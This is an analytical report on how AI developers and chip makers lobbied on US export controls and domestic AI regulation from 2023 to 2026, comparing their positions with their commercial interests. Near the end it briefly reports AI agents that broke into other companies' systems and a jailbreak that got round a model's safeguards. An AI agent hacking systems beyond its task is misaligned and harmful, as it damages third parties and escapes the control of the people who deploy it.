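AMD also sought approval to sell its MI325X to China, so both chip designers took the side one would expect from their financial interests. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, had said in September 2025 that the most advanced chips should be under export controls, but she emphasized the opportunity to spread American technology abroad more.

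Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the H200 decision "a big mistake" at the World Economic Forum in Davos that January. eWeek's *Davos 2026* (2026) reports that he compared it to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and boasting that Boeing had made the casings. He argued that the shortage of chips was one of the main things holding Chinese developers back.

Amodei's company, Anthropic, had an interest in keeping those developers short of chips. But Nvidia and Microsoft had announced plans two months earlier to invest up to $15 billion in Anthropic, so Amodei was criticising an investor as well as a supplier.

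The H200 decision brought Nvidia less business than either side might have expected. Faisal reports that by December 2026 Nvidia had stopped selling H200s under licence and had told investors to expect no revenue from China, although it had earned $2.4 billion there in the latest quarter from less advanced chips.

### Renting chips to Chinese companies

Export controls did not stop Chinese developers from renting American chips in data centres outside China. In early 2025 CSIS expected ByteDance, TikTok's owner, to lease 628 megawatts of capacity in Malaysia by 2027. Building that capacity and filling it with AI chips would cost roughly $22 billion to $31 billion, much of which could go to Nvidia.

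A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*. The rule threatens Nvidia's sales and the income of data-centre owners in South-East Asia, but could help American developers by slowing their Chinese competitors.

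The Commerce Department issued the rule as an interim final rule, which normally takes effect before companies have commented. It is therefore much weaker evidence of companies' positions than a bill they spend months supporting or opposing. On November 30, Nvidia announced that smaller cloud companies outside the United States would have to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track chips for government audits. Chip sellers may prefer to design their own tracking rather than accept whatever the government might require.

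### Three bills in the 2026 defence package

The largest dispute concerned three bills that lawmakers moved in July 2026 to add to the next annual defence bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The December versions would do the following.

- The AI OVERWATCH Act would ban sales of chips as advanced as Nvidia's Blackwell generation to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. Congress would have 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. The act also covers remote access.
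- The Chip Security Act would require companies to track the location of advanced AI chips that they ship abroad, or to monitor their inventory.
- The MATCH Act would press allies to stop companies such as ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron from selling certain chip-making machines to China. Allies would have 150 days to match American controls.

On September 3 the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade association whose members include Google, OpenAI and Nvidia, asked the House and Senate armed services committees to remove all three. It argued that the bills would weaken American companies in global markets and called 18 months "an eternity".

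Anthropic supported the bills and left ITI over the letter, according to *Anthropic breaks from major tech group over chips* (Curi, 2026). ITI replied that opposing the bills was the "broad consensus position" of its members and that many other businesses also opposed them.

The three bills affect Anthropic's interests differently. A ban on Blackwell sales could slow Chinese developers and leave more chips for American buyers. Tracking chips would mainly make smuggling harder. The MATCH Act would not give Anthropic more chips in the near future, and would help it only by slowing China's chip production. Anthropic's support for all three suggests that it cares more about limiting China's compute than about getting cheaper chips for itself. That could be for commercial reasons, security reasons or both.

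Nvidia had a commercial reason to support the MATCH Act, because better machines in China would help Huawei make competing chips. But ITI, a trade association that includes Nvidia, opposed the act along with the two that would restrict Nvidia's own sales. Perhaps Nvidia feared Chinese retaliation or went along with other members. A trade association's letter is weak evidence of what any one member wants, since a member that disagrees may not think the matter is worth a public argument.

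Some supporters had no obvious commercial interest in chips. Curi mentions two conservative groups, Heritage Action and American Compass, and says the bills had significant support from both parties. In Yandle's terms, the two groups were "Baptists", who support a rule on moral grounds. Anthropic was either a Baptist or a "bootlegger", who supports a rule because they profit from it.

The House passed its version of the defence bill by 216 votes to 212 in July, a week after Senate Democrats had blocked the Senate's. Most Democrats voted against the House bill because of the war in Iran, according to Lee (2026) in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*. The chip measures moved forward again on December 3, when Senator Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval they needed to be added to the defence package.

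House Republicans published the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on December 8, 2026. The bill contained all three measures, and the House could vote on it within days, according to *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026). It would still need to pass the Senate before it could become law. Negotiators had softened the MATCH Act so that companies such as ASML could still service restricted machines in China with American permission.

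Anthropic's support probably explains little of this progress. The White House helped defeat the GAIN AI Act in 2025 but gave lawmakers technical help with the new bills. Shepardson and Freifeld also report that the measures gained momentum from revelations about Huang's relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer now under investigation.

Nvidia's tone had changed by then. Huang (2026) told the Senate in written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, that America should always get the most advanced chips first and have access to more of them than any other country. That is close to the principle behind the GAIN AI Act. Senator Jim Banks, who had championed the act, asked Huang why he now seemed to support what his company had lobbied against.

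Huang's change of position fits the theory that commercial interests shape companies' arguments, because Nvidia had few advanced sales left to lose in China. But he was also under investigation, which gave him other reasons to agree with senators, and his statement still put the worldwide use of American technology first among his principles.

### Counting hits and misses

The table compares each company's position with what profit alone would predict. A "hit" matches a clear prediction based on the company's role, and a "miss" contradicts one. "Fits the details" means that the company's role left its interest unclear, but its business plans or the details of the rule settled it.

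| Rule or decision | Company | Position | Predicted by profit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Diffusion Rule | Nvidia | Against | Against | Hit |
| AI Diffusion Rule | Anthropic | For, with tighter limits | For | Hit |
| AI Diffusion Rule | Oracle | Against | Against, because of Malaysia | Fits the details |
| AI Diffusion Rule | OpenAI | For, with looser limits outside China | The same, if it wanted data centres abroad | Fits the details |
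| AI Diffusion Rule | Microsoft | Against the Tier 2 caps | Unclear | Not counted |
| GAIN AI Act | Nvidia | Against | Against | Hit |
| GAIN AI Act | Microsoft | For | For, while short of chips | Fits the details |
| GAIN AI Act | Amazon | Reportedly for | For, while short of chips | Fits the details |
| H20 and H200 sales | Nvidia | For | For | Hit |
| H200-class sales | AMD | For | For | Hit |
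| H200 sales | Anthropic | Against | Against, unless it feared its supplier | Hit |
| All three 2026 bills | Anthropic | For | For | Hit |
| AI OVERWATCH and Chip Security Acts | Nvidia | Against in September, through ITI | Against | Hit |
| MATCH Act | Nvidia | Against in September, through ITI | For, because it holds back Huawei | Miss |
| All three 2026 bills | OpenAI | Against, through ITI | For | Miss |
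| All three 2026 bills | Google | Against, through ITI | Unclear | Not counted |

In eight of the ten clear cases, companies took the position that would be expected from their profit motive. Another four cases fit that explanation only when the details are considered, and they should count for less because it is easy to find a suitable detail once a company's position is known. Both exceptions among the clear cases depend on treating ITI's position as that of its members.

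Getting eight of the ten positions right is weaker evidence than it seems. Guessing "for" or "against" by coin toss would get at least eight right about 5% of the time, but that figure assumes the ten positions are independent. Seven of the eight correct predictions are about Nvidia and Anthropic. Nvidia would oppose almost any rule that cut its sales, so predicting its position correctly a fourth time adds little evidence.

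If each company is counted once, only four have a clear prediction. Nvidia, AMD and Anthropic mostly behaved as predicted, and OpenAI did not. Random guessing would get at least three of the four right 31% of the time.

The comparison is enough to show that companies' positions are related to their interests, mostly because the chip sellers are so consistent. The evidence is much weaker for developers. The comparison also can't show that interest caused any position, because Anthropic would have taken the same side every time if it sincerely believed in export controls.

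### When similar developers disagree

Anthropic resigned from ITI because the group opposed a ban on Blackwell sales to China, while OpenAI is a member. In theory, both companies have the same reason to support the ban, since they sell similar products, compete with the same Chinese developers and mostly use chips that other companies own.

OpenAI's finances offer a possible explanation. If OpenAI earned all the AMD shares it can get by installing AMD's chips, a $10 rise in the share price would be worth $1.6 billion to it, and sales to China could help raise that price. Nvidia has also agreed to invest in OpenAI, which gives OpenAI a reason not to offend its supplier.

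This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't predict which side OpenAI would take. If OpenAI had supported the bills, the same theory would have explained that by its need for scarce chips and its Chinese competitors. The difference could also come from what each company's leaders believe about China, or from how much they mind disagreeing with the rest of the industry.

### When a buyer attacks its supplier

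Amodei attacked a supplier's sales to China in much harsher language than he needed to, despite the risk of losing the supplier's goodwill. This is the best evidence in these disputes that Anthropic would accept some commercial risk for its position.

The risk to Anthropic may have been small, though. Anthropic had Google's and Amazon's chips as alternatives, and Nvidia would have hurt its own investment in Anthropic by cutting it off. Anthropic also kept getting access to Nvidia's hardware after Davos, through its deal with SpaceX. The investment gave Anthropic no stake in Nvidia, so Anthropic would not share in any profits from selling chips to China.

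The timing of Anthropic's departure from ITI also bears on its motives. By September 2026, its long contracts with Google and Amazon may have reduced what it could gain from a fall in chip prices, yet its support for export controls did not weaken. If it had mainly wanted cheaper chips, it should have cared less about the bills by then. But the contracts did not reduce its interest in slowing Chinese competitors, so a commercial motive remains possible.

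### When a company both sells and uses chips

Theory could not predict whether Google, Amazon and Microsoft would act more like chip buyers or chip sellers, but it is better at predicting companies' positions on the details of each rule.

Microsoft opposed the Diffusion Rule's caps in February 2025 and supported the GAIN AI Act nine months later. Its business interests explain both positions better than a general view of export controls would. The Diffusion Rule restricted where Microsoft could expand, while the GAIN AI Act would have restricted only its suppliers' sales to China and given Microsoft higher priority for chips. Amazon's reported support for the act also fits its business. It designs its own chips, but mainly for its own data centres, so a limit on sales to China would have cost it little.

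Google has a reason to support the 2026 bills because its models compete with China's, but chip tracking and export bans could make its TPUs harder to sell. ITI's letter is too general to show which of these mattered to Google, or whether Google had a strong view.

Comparing one company's positions on different rules seems more useful than comparing different companies, because the company's leaders and their general beliefs stay much the same. Microsoft supported the export rule that helped it and opposed the one that hindered it. Huang said little against controls on chip-making machines in December 2024, but Nvidia bitterly opposed controls on its own chips a month later.

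Anthropic supported every one of these restrictions on which it took a public position, and it had some commercial reason to support each, so its record provides no such contrast. A better test would be an export rule that Anthropic's security arguments support but that would clearly cost it money, such as a limit on building its own data centres in countries with poor security.

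## How company positions on domestic AI regulation changed over time

Chip export rules mostly restrict sellers such as Nvidia, while domestic rules on AI models restrict the developers. Several developers have changed their position on domestic rules since 2023. OpenAI and Microsoft called for government licensing, then warned against it two years later.

### The China argument before 2023

American technology companies used competition with China as an argument against domestic rules long before they were short of AI chips. In April 2018 a news photographer photographed the notes Mark Zuckerberg brought to a congressional hearing about Facebook. In case anyone suggested breaking up the company, the notes included the reply that American technology companies were a key national asset and that a break-up would strengthen Chinese ones. Zuckerberg also told senators that restricting facial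 recognition could cause American companies to fall behind Chinese competitors.

The AI Now Institute's *Tracking the US and China AI Arms Race*, a timeline from a research group critical of large technology companies, lists dozens of statements about competition with China between 2017 and 2023. In 2021 the House of Representatives was considering bills to limit mergers by large technology platforms and make them share data with competitors. CCIA, a trade association whose members included Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook, published a paper calling the bills a risk to national security. Twelve former security officials then signed a similar letter, and Politico found that all twelve had ties to organisations funded by or linked to large technology companies. In 2022 a vice president of the US Chamber of Commerce used the race with China as an argument against a federal privacy bill.

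The AI Now Institute points out that China was tightening its own rules at the time, with tougher antitrust enforcement against Alibaba and Tencent and a growing body of data-protection law. This contradicts the claim that Chinese companies faced no restrictions, though those restrictions may still have burdened them less than the American proposals would have burdened Facebook. The timeline is a collection of examples, so it doesn't measure how often companies used the argument. It also includes heads of the CIA and FBI, who had no obvious commercial reason to worry about China.

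In 2018, Facebook cited China when arguing against regulation because it wanted to avoid rules on data and mergers. It was not protecting a large stock of AI chips. When a developer makes the same argument today, its chips may also have little to do with it.

Companies later also used the argument to ask for government help. The AI Now Institute found in 2025 that the argument had become a case for subsidies and export controls, which made it a "double-edged sword" for companies such as Nvidia and Oracle that wanted to sell abroad.

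### Licensing proposals in 2023

In May 2023 Sam Altman told a Senate committee that he would create an agency to license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and give it the power to revoke licences, according to Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI*. The Washington Times (2023) reported that Altman thought the rules could depend on computing power, but preferred them to depend on what a model can do. A compute threshold is easier to apply because a developer knows roughly how much computing a model will need before training starts, but may not know what the model can do until afterwards.

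Microsoft, then OpenAI's largest investor and only cloud provider, endorsed the idea the following week. In its policy paper *Governing AI*, Microsoft proposed that developers of the most capable models give advance notice of large training runs, assess the risks, and have internal and outside experts test the models before release. It suggested identifying these models by a compute threshold at first, and soon replacing that with a threshold based on their abilities.

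Microsoft also wanted licences for the data centres that run these models. An operator would need to meet standards for cybersecurity and physical security, and possibly show that it complied with export controls. Microsoft was asking the government to regulate its own cloud business, but smaller cloud companies would have found the standards harder to meet, and any that failed would have been unable to serve the leading developers. Microsoft said that developers should have several licensed providers to choose from and be free to build their own data centres. Although it would have been subject to the rules, it also offered to help the government decide which models needed a licence and on what conditions.

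AI as Normal Technology's *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* described the lobbying for licences as regulatory capture. It argued that licensing would leave only a handful of companies able to build leading models, and would contain dangerous abilities for a few years at most. Falcon, one of the best open models of the time, took 384 GPUs two months to train, at an estimated cost of less than $1 million. The cost of training an image-recognition model to a given standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving about every 15 months.

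Futurism reported that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Dario Amodei and Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis of attempting regulatory capture. Meta had an interest too, because it published its models' weights, and it is hard to see how a company could comply with a licence that makes it responsible for a model anyone can copy. JD Supra reported a similar objection from the researcher Andrew Ng, who thought rules based on model size would favour incumbents.

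The charge that regulation holds back small competitors is stronger against licences than against compute thresholds. An agency that can refuse a licence can keep a newcomer out altogether, while a high threshold with no licence attached doesn't affect most newcomers. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, for example, required companies to report training runs of more than 10^26 operations. On H100s rented for $2 an hour and running at 40% of their peak speed, such a run would cost about $140 million. DeepSeek's V3, whose final training run cost $5.6 million, would have been far below the threshold. Missing a model as good as V3 is an obvious weakness in a safety rule, but it also means that the threshold would do little to hold back small competitors.

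Large companies did not agree about licensing. Axios (2023) reported that Google and IBM preferred to rely on existing agencies, and that IBM called licensing "an enormous obstacle". Meta had not taken a position. Stability AI, a smaller developer, worried that licensing would shut out all but a handful of companies. If licences mainly protected incumbents, Google stood to gain about as much as OpenAI, so its opposition counts against the simplest version of the capture theory.

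Some people without a commercial stake shared the critics' worry. Senator Josh Hawley, who was himself proposing a licensing law, said that a system only the largest companies could comply with would defeat the purpose. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024) described licensing as impractical and anti-competitive, but still called for a dedicated regulator to enforce standards.

Paul Barrett of New York University predicted that companies would welcome regulation in general but find fault with each specific bill. Microsoft did not fit this pattern at first. In September 2023, its *Developing and deploying AI responsibly* (2023) supported the licensing framework that Hawley had written with Senator Richard Blumenthal.

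### California's first safety bill

California's SB 1047 tested Barrett's prediction in 2024. It would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut the models down. The state could have sued them over catastrophic harm.

OpenAI opposed California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, in August 2024, arguing that the federal government should handle the dangers of leading models and that the bill could drive companies out of the state. Google and Meta opposed it too. Anthropic first asked for major changes, including removing the state's power to act before harm occurred. After legislators made some of those changes, Anthropic told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Newsom vetoed it, partly because it covered only the largest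 models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

Barrett's prediction was right about OpenAI, though a company can oppose a state law and still want a federal one. Anthropic also thought the first version of the legislation was not quite right, but it eventually stopped objecting.

The size of a company's chip stock does not explain these positions. All four developers could expect to train models above the threshold, and Google had far more chips than Anthropic. If chip-rich companies wanted costly rules to hold back companies with fewer chips, Google should have supported the bill most strongly.

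Opponents of SB 1047 also used the China argument. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes a campaign website, paid for by Andreessen Horowitz, that warned Californians the bill would let China take the lead in AI. Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI start-ups, so its use of the argument again suggests that the argument appeals to companies that dislike regulation, whether or not they own many chips.

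### From licences to voluntary cooperation

By March 2025, OpenAI had stopped asking for federal licences. In its advice to the White House on the forthcoming AI Action Plan, OpenAI (2025) proposed that companies work with the federal government on a "purely voluntary" basis. Companies that took part would share information about their models and the risks. In return, they would get help with security threats, an easier route to government contracts and protection from state laws on the safety of leading models. OpenAI named SB 1047 as an example of such a law.

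Overriding state laws in this way is called federal preemption, and OpenAI acknowledged that it would require an act of Congress. A reasonable argument for preemption is that a company that has to follow many different state laws spends money on paperwork that makes nobody safer, and state legislators had introduced 781 AI bills by early March that year. A single national standard would solve that problem, but OpenAI proposed replacing binding state rules with a voluntary federal programme, which would have left no binding rules of this kind.

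OpenAI based much of its case on China. Its submission mentioned the country in every policy proposal, and more than 30 times in total by Transformer's count. OpenAI argued that state laws were easier to enforce against American companies than Chinese ones, and that this difference could help China catch up.

Altman returned to the Senate that May. Senator Ted Cruz asked how harmful it would be if America followed the European Union and created a "heavy-handed prior approval" process for AI. Altman replied that it "would be disastrous", according to the transcript published by Tech Policy Press. Brad Smith of Microsoft agreed and said that pre-approval requirements, including any that states imposed, would slow innovation. Microsoft had asked for such requirements two years earlier.

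Cruz worded his question in a way that encouraged that answer, and Altman did not reject every rule. He agreed with another senator that regulation should depend on risk, and he was happy for the government to adopt standards once the industry had developed them. But a licence is a form of prior approval, and he gave no sign that he still wanted one.

The China argument has some force here. If an American law delays American models and Chinese developers ignore it, the American lead shrinks by an amount that depends on the rule. In January 2026 Hassabis estimated that China was roughly six months behind. A government review that held back each new model for 30 days would use up about a sixth of that lead. The loss would not grow with every new model, because developers could keep working on the next one during the review. A licence that took a year to obtain, or a rule that stopped training,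 would be far more damaging.

China also requires a security assessment and a government filing before a company offers an AI service to the public, as Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) point out in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*. More than 700 models had completed the filing by the end of 2025. Much of this system exists to control political content, so it may do little to prevent the dangers that worry American safety advocates. But it shows that a country can review models before release and still have an industry that advances quickly.

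### State laws and preemption after 2025

Google asked for preemption at the same time as OpenAI. Google's submission, quoted by TechTarget, called for policies that would override "a chaotic patchwork" of state rules on leading models. This was a smaller change for Google than for OpenAI, because Google had never wanted a new AI regulator. Meta funded the American Edge Project, whose chief executive argued that a patchwork of state laws would help China surge ahead.

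The House voted in May 2025 to stop states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Amodei publicly opposed the ban, arguing that it was too blunt and that Congress should instead require developers nationwide to disclose how they test their models. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

California then passed a milder law, SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025. It makes developers of leading models publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Anthropic endorsed the bill before it passed. OpenAI had asked Newsom to treat companies as complying with state rules if they had signed up to similar European or federal ones.

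Anthropic is very unlikely to have supported SB 53 to raise start-ups' costs, because the law's main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Even if complying cost such a developer $20 million a year, that would be less than 4% of its revenue. But Anthropic already published a safety plan, so supporting the law cost it little. Its endorsement is therefore weak evidence of whether it would accept a rule that was expensive to follow.

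### The controls of June 2026

Anthropic soon asked for a much stricter rule. In his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published on June 11, 2026, Amodei proposed that outside experts test every model trained with more than a set amount of compute, and that the government be able to block the release of any that posed an unacceptable risk.

This looks more like Anthropic's return to an older position than the reversal of a long-standing one that Graylin and Rosenwasser describe. In July 2023, Amodei told senators that new models should have to pass safety tests before release, and he compared the models to aircraft, as the 2026 essay did. Anthropic's requests were weakest between then and the essay, when it mainly supported transparency laws.

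Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026) argues that the proposal would serve Anthropic commercially. Anthropic has already paid for extensive safety testing, so a law requiring everyone to do it would cost Anthropic little but burden start-ups, universities and open-source developers. The proposal would also advertise Anthropic's strength in safety to investors before it sold shares. The first argument seems weaker than the second, because a high compute threshold would exempt nearly all start-ups and universities. The second also has a limit, since investors might not welcome a government power to block the company's main product.

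President Trump delayed an order that would have set up voluntary reporting of new AI models, saying it might threaten America's lead over China, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*. A few weeks later, on June 2, he signed a shorter order that set up a voluntary review of models before release and explicitly barred mandatory licensing.

On June 12, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Officials worried that a possible jailbreak, a way around the models' safeguards, could help hackers. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities in real time, so it withdrew both models for everyone. It was the first time the United States had applied export controls to an AI model instead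 of to the chips used to train one.

Anthropic objected in a statement, which Fudan University quotes, that the jailbreak was "narrow" and that other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, offered the same ability. Nvidia had used similar reasoning about Huawei when it opposed limits on its own chips. Anthropic was now the seller facing a control, and like Nvidia it argued that its customers could get much the same thing elsewhere. That claim may be more accurate for one company's product than for the other's.

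The company's objection did not contradict Amodei's essay, which had proposed tests by outside experts and a power to stop dangerous releases. The Commerce Department instead used a law written for exports to restrict models that were already on sale, and sorted users by nationality. A company could have objected to this whether it sincerely wanted Amodei's system or only wanted rules for its competitors.

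The government lifted the controls on July 1. Anthropic was earning $30 billion a year by the end of March. At that rate, 19 days without the two models would have cost it about $156 million for every 10% of its sales that depended on them.

Competitors took advantage of the order. The Chinese developer Z.ai released an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, the next day and advertised it as free of borders. Graylin and Rosenwasser treat this as a response to the controls, but Z.ai must have trained the model earlier, so it can only have adapted the release date and the marketing. Palantir, an American defence contractor, advised customers around the world to use open-weight models so they could "control their fate". Its chief executive had previously argued that America must dominate AI. Palantir sells software that works with many companies' models, so it loses little when customers switch between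 them.

In CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, William Reinsch, a former head of US export controls, writes that strict controls have pushed foreign buyers to other suppliers before, for example in satellites and encryption. But he is also sceptical of technology companies that promise to fix every security problem, because experience suggests that no fix is permanent. On that view, the government had reason to worry even if this jailbreak was minor.

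Soon afterwards, OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A request is legally weaker than an order, but OpenAI had just seen the controls placed on Anthropic. Axios reported that critics already saw those controls as a de facto licensing system. OpenAI was now close to needing the prior approval that Altman had proposed in 2023 and condemned in 2025, although no law required it and no dedicated agency administered it.

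### The White House accord

On September 29, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement that Trump called "morally binding" (Basu, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026). It calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and oversight by independent boards, and mentions possible future laws. The companies also promised to try to stop their AI tools from hacking other systems (The Straits Times, *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives on safety controls*, 2026).

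That promise followed reports from OpenAI and Anthropic that their AI agents had broken into other companies' systems. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. The companies may have accepted audits because the incidents alarmed them, or because a voluntary agreement might satisfy the public and make a law less likely.

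The accord was close to what OpenAI had asked for in 2025 but fell well short of Amodei's proposal. Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start". David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, treated it as a success and said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. Nvidia also signed, with little effect on its business because the accord does not limit how many chips its customers can buy.

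### Why a change of position does not reveal its cause

Nobody can know for certain whether commercial interest changed OpenAI's position, because that would require knowing what Altman would have said in May 2025 if OpenAI's business had stayed the same and everything else had changed as it did. The table shows how much else was changing when companies shifted their positions.

| Company and period | Change in position | Its business | The government | The evidence |
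|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, May 2023 to May 2025 | From proposing licences to opposing prior approval | Smaller lead over rivals; much greater need for data centres | A new president, who had revoked Biden's AI order | More capable models; DeepSeek close behind |
| Microsoft, September 2023 to May 2025 | From supporting licences to opposing prior approval | Much higher spending on data centres | The same change | The same changes |
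| Anthropic, September 2025 to June 2026 | From transparency laws to a government power to block models | Much higher revenue; a share sale approaching | The same president, who had just ruled out licensing | Models with strong hacking abilities |

Tech Brew's *Sam Altman changes his tune in the Senate* (2025) noted that another party was in power when Altman testified again. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, guessed that Altman was representing his business and fitting in with the political mood. Both motives are plausible. If the mood mattered most, Altman would probably ask for licences again under a president who wants them, whereas a change driven by OpenAI's business would probably last.

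OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in August 2024, before Trump won the 2024 election and DeepSeek released R1, so neither event can explain its opposition to that bill. They could still explain why OpenAI later stopped calling for federal licensing.

More capable models are probably more dangerous, which is a reason for stricter rules, but OpenAI and Microsoft moved towards favouring looser ones. Growing danger therefore cannot explain their change. China's progress could, but it was both a security concern and a commercial threat, so it is consistent with both sincere and selfish motives.

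Google faced the same new president and the same Chinese competitors as OpenAI and Microsoft, but its position did not change. It opposed a new AI regulator in 2023 and state rules in 2025. This is only limited evidence that something specific to OpenAI and Microsoft caused their change, because Google had never supported licensing and so had much less room to move away from regulation.

If the comparison starts in 2017, OpenAI's arguments in 2025 look like a return to an old theme, and the licensing proposal looks like the exception. Transformer cites a *New Yorker* report that in 2017 Altman told US intelligence officials that China had launched a huge project to build human-level AI, and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. Transformer discloses that its main funder has close links with Anthropic,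 a competitor of OpenAI, so the original report is worth checking.

Comparisons over a few weeks are more reliable because fewer other things can change. Between June 11 and July 1, 2026, Anthropic proposed that the government block models and then had its own models blocked, while the president stayed the same and the evidence about AI's dangers changed little. Anthropic disputed the decision but continued to support regulation. In late September, Basu still described Amodei as the industry's most prominent advocate of slowing the development of leading models. A company that wanted strict rules only for others would have had a good reason to drop its support. But withdrawing a proposal so soon after publishing it would have been embarrassing, and the controls lasted less than three weeks, so Anthropic never learned how much a long ban would hurt it.

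## Tests of the national-security arguments themselves

Anthropic wants to keep advanced chips out of China, and Nvidia has argued for selling them there. Each company says its policy would make America safer, and each would profit from it. Which is right depends on how many chips China can make, what its developers do when they can't get American ones, and whether a lead in AI makes America safer. Researchers who sell neither chips nor AI models have studied some of these questions, and Chinese developers have described their chip shortages.

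### The case for denying chips

The fullest case for denying chips to China is Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from May that describes two possible futures. In one, the United States has tightened its export controls and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead. In the other, Chinese developers are a few months behind, and the Chinese state uses their models for surveillance, hacking and war. The argument has four premises:

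1. Compute matters more than anything else in building and running the most capable AI.
2. The United States and its allies have far more compute than China, which cannot soon make enough chips to catch up.
3. Export controls preserve this lead, and stricter controls would widen it.
4. Americans and people in other democracies are safer when the lead is large.

The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* points out that Anthropic published the paper during President Trump's visit to China, while Congress was debating chip controls. The Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily replied with *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026). The timing and the alleged anxiety may reveal something about Anthropic's motives, but they don't affect whether the four premises are true.

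### The case for selling them

Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, made the opposite case in 2025. Their argument also has four premises:

1. Chinese developers will keep building on American chips if they can buy them.
2. If they can't, they will buy from Huawei and other Chinese companies, which will use the money to catch up.
3. A China that relies on American technology is easier to influence and has less of its own to offer other countries.
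4. America is safer when as much of the world's AI as possible runs on American technology.

Huang gave the Senate a milder version in his written statement of December 3, 2026. Its three principles were that the world should build its AI infrastructure on American technology, that America should get the most advanced chips first and more of them than any other country, and that open models matter to America's freedom to innovate. He did not mention Huawei or ask to sell advanced chips to China, and he admitted that he "did not see clearly enough, until recently" Nvidia's place in geopolitics.

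His second principle would still allow very large sales to China. McGuire estimated in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that three million of Nvidia's H200s would equal about 9% of Nvidia's 2026 output of computing power. If China bought that many, America could still get better chips first and keep a much larger share, but China would receive more than three times as much computing power as Huawei is likely to make this year. McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, supports export controls.

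### How many chips China can make

Anthropic's paper puts Huawei's output at 4% of Nvidia's compute in 2026 and 2% in 2027. These figures match McGuire's high estimate, which assumes Huawei makes far more chips than most analysts expected. McGuire's middle estimate would have supported Anthropic's argument better.

Other researchers have reached similar results. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Epoch AI analysts Somala and Bye (2026) multiplied the number of chips each company makes by the performance of each chip. Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, another think tank. *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, published by Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, gives a further figure.

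| Estimate | Huawei's compute output in 2026 | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| McGuire, high | 4% | Nvidia |
| McGuire, middle | Under 3% | Nvidia |
| Somala and Bye | About 4% | Nvidia |
| Epoch AI, upper limit | 6% | Nvidia |
| Epoch AI, with Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory only | About 1% | Nvidia |
| Institute for Progress | 1–2% | All US production |
| Perry World House, newest chips only | Under 1% | Huawei's US competitors |

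These estimates agree partly because they rely on some of the same product plans and press reports. Analysts have also underestimated Huawei before. McGuire's high case assumed 800,000 chips in 2025, which was double the highest public estimate at the time. Epoch AI now thinks Huawei made about that many. But Nvidia sold 4.5 million much more powerful chips that year.

Huawei may also struggle to keep growing, because it has relied on foreign parts. Epoch AI expects it to make 1.5 million chips in 2026. About 430,000 of them would use foreign memory that Huawei had stockpiled or smuggled in by the end of 2025, and that supply should run out this year. Another 750,000 would use slower memory.

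Comparing Huawei's output with Nvidia's exaggerates the American lead in compute, because Chinese companies also own Nvidia chips that they bought legally or smuggled in, and they rent more abroad. Epoch AI estimates that the United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China, while Nvidia outproduces Huawei by about 25 to one.

### Whether compute decides who leads

Chinese developers say they are short of chips. According to McGuire, DeepSeek has repeatedly called access to compute its biggest constraint, most recently in a December 2025 technical paper. Anthropic quotes an executive at a Chinese cloud company who said that supplying restricted American chips would have a "huge, really huge" impact. These companies might exaggerate the shortage to persuade Washington to relax its controls or Beijing to help them. But they also need investors, who may not like to hear about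 a shortage.

Anthropic's paper also attributes China's progress to distillation, which means training a model on a better model's answers. In February Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Outsiders can't check those numbers, but Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents and found organisations using American models' output to make up for the chip controls (carried by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026).

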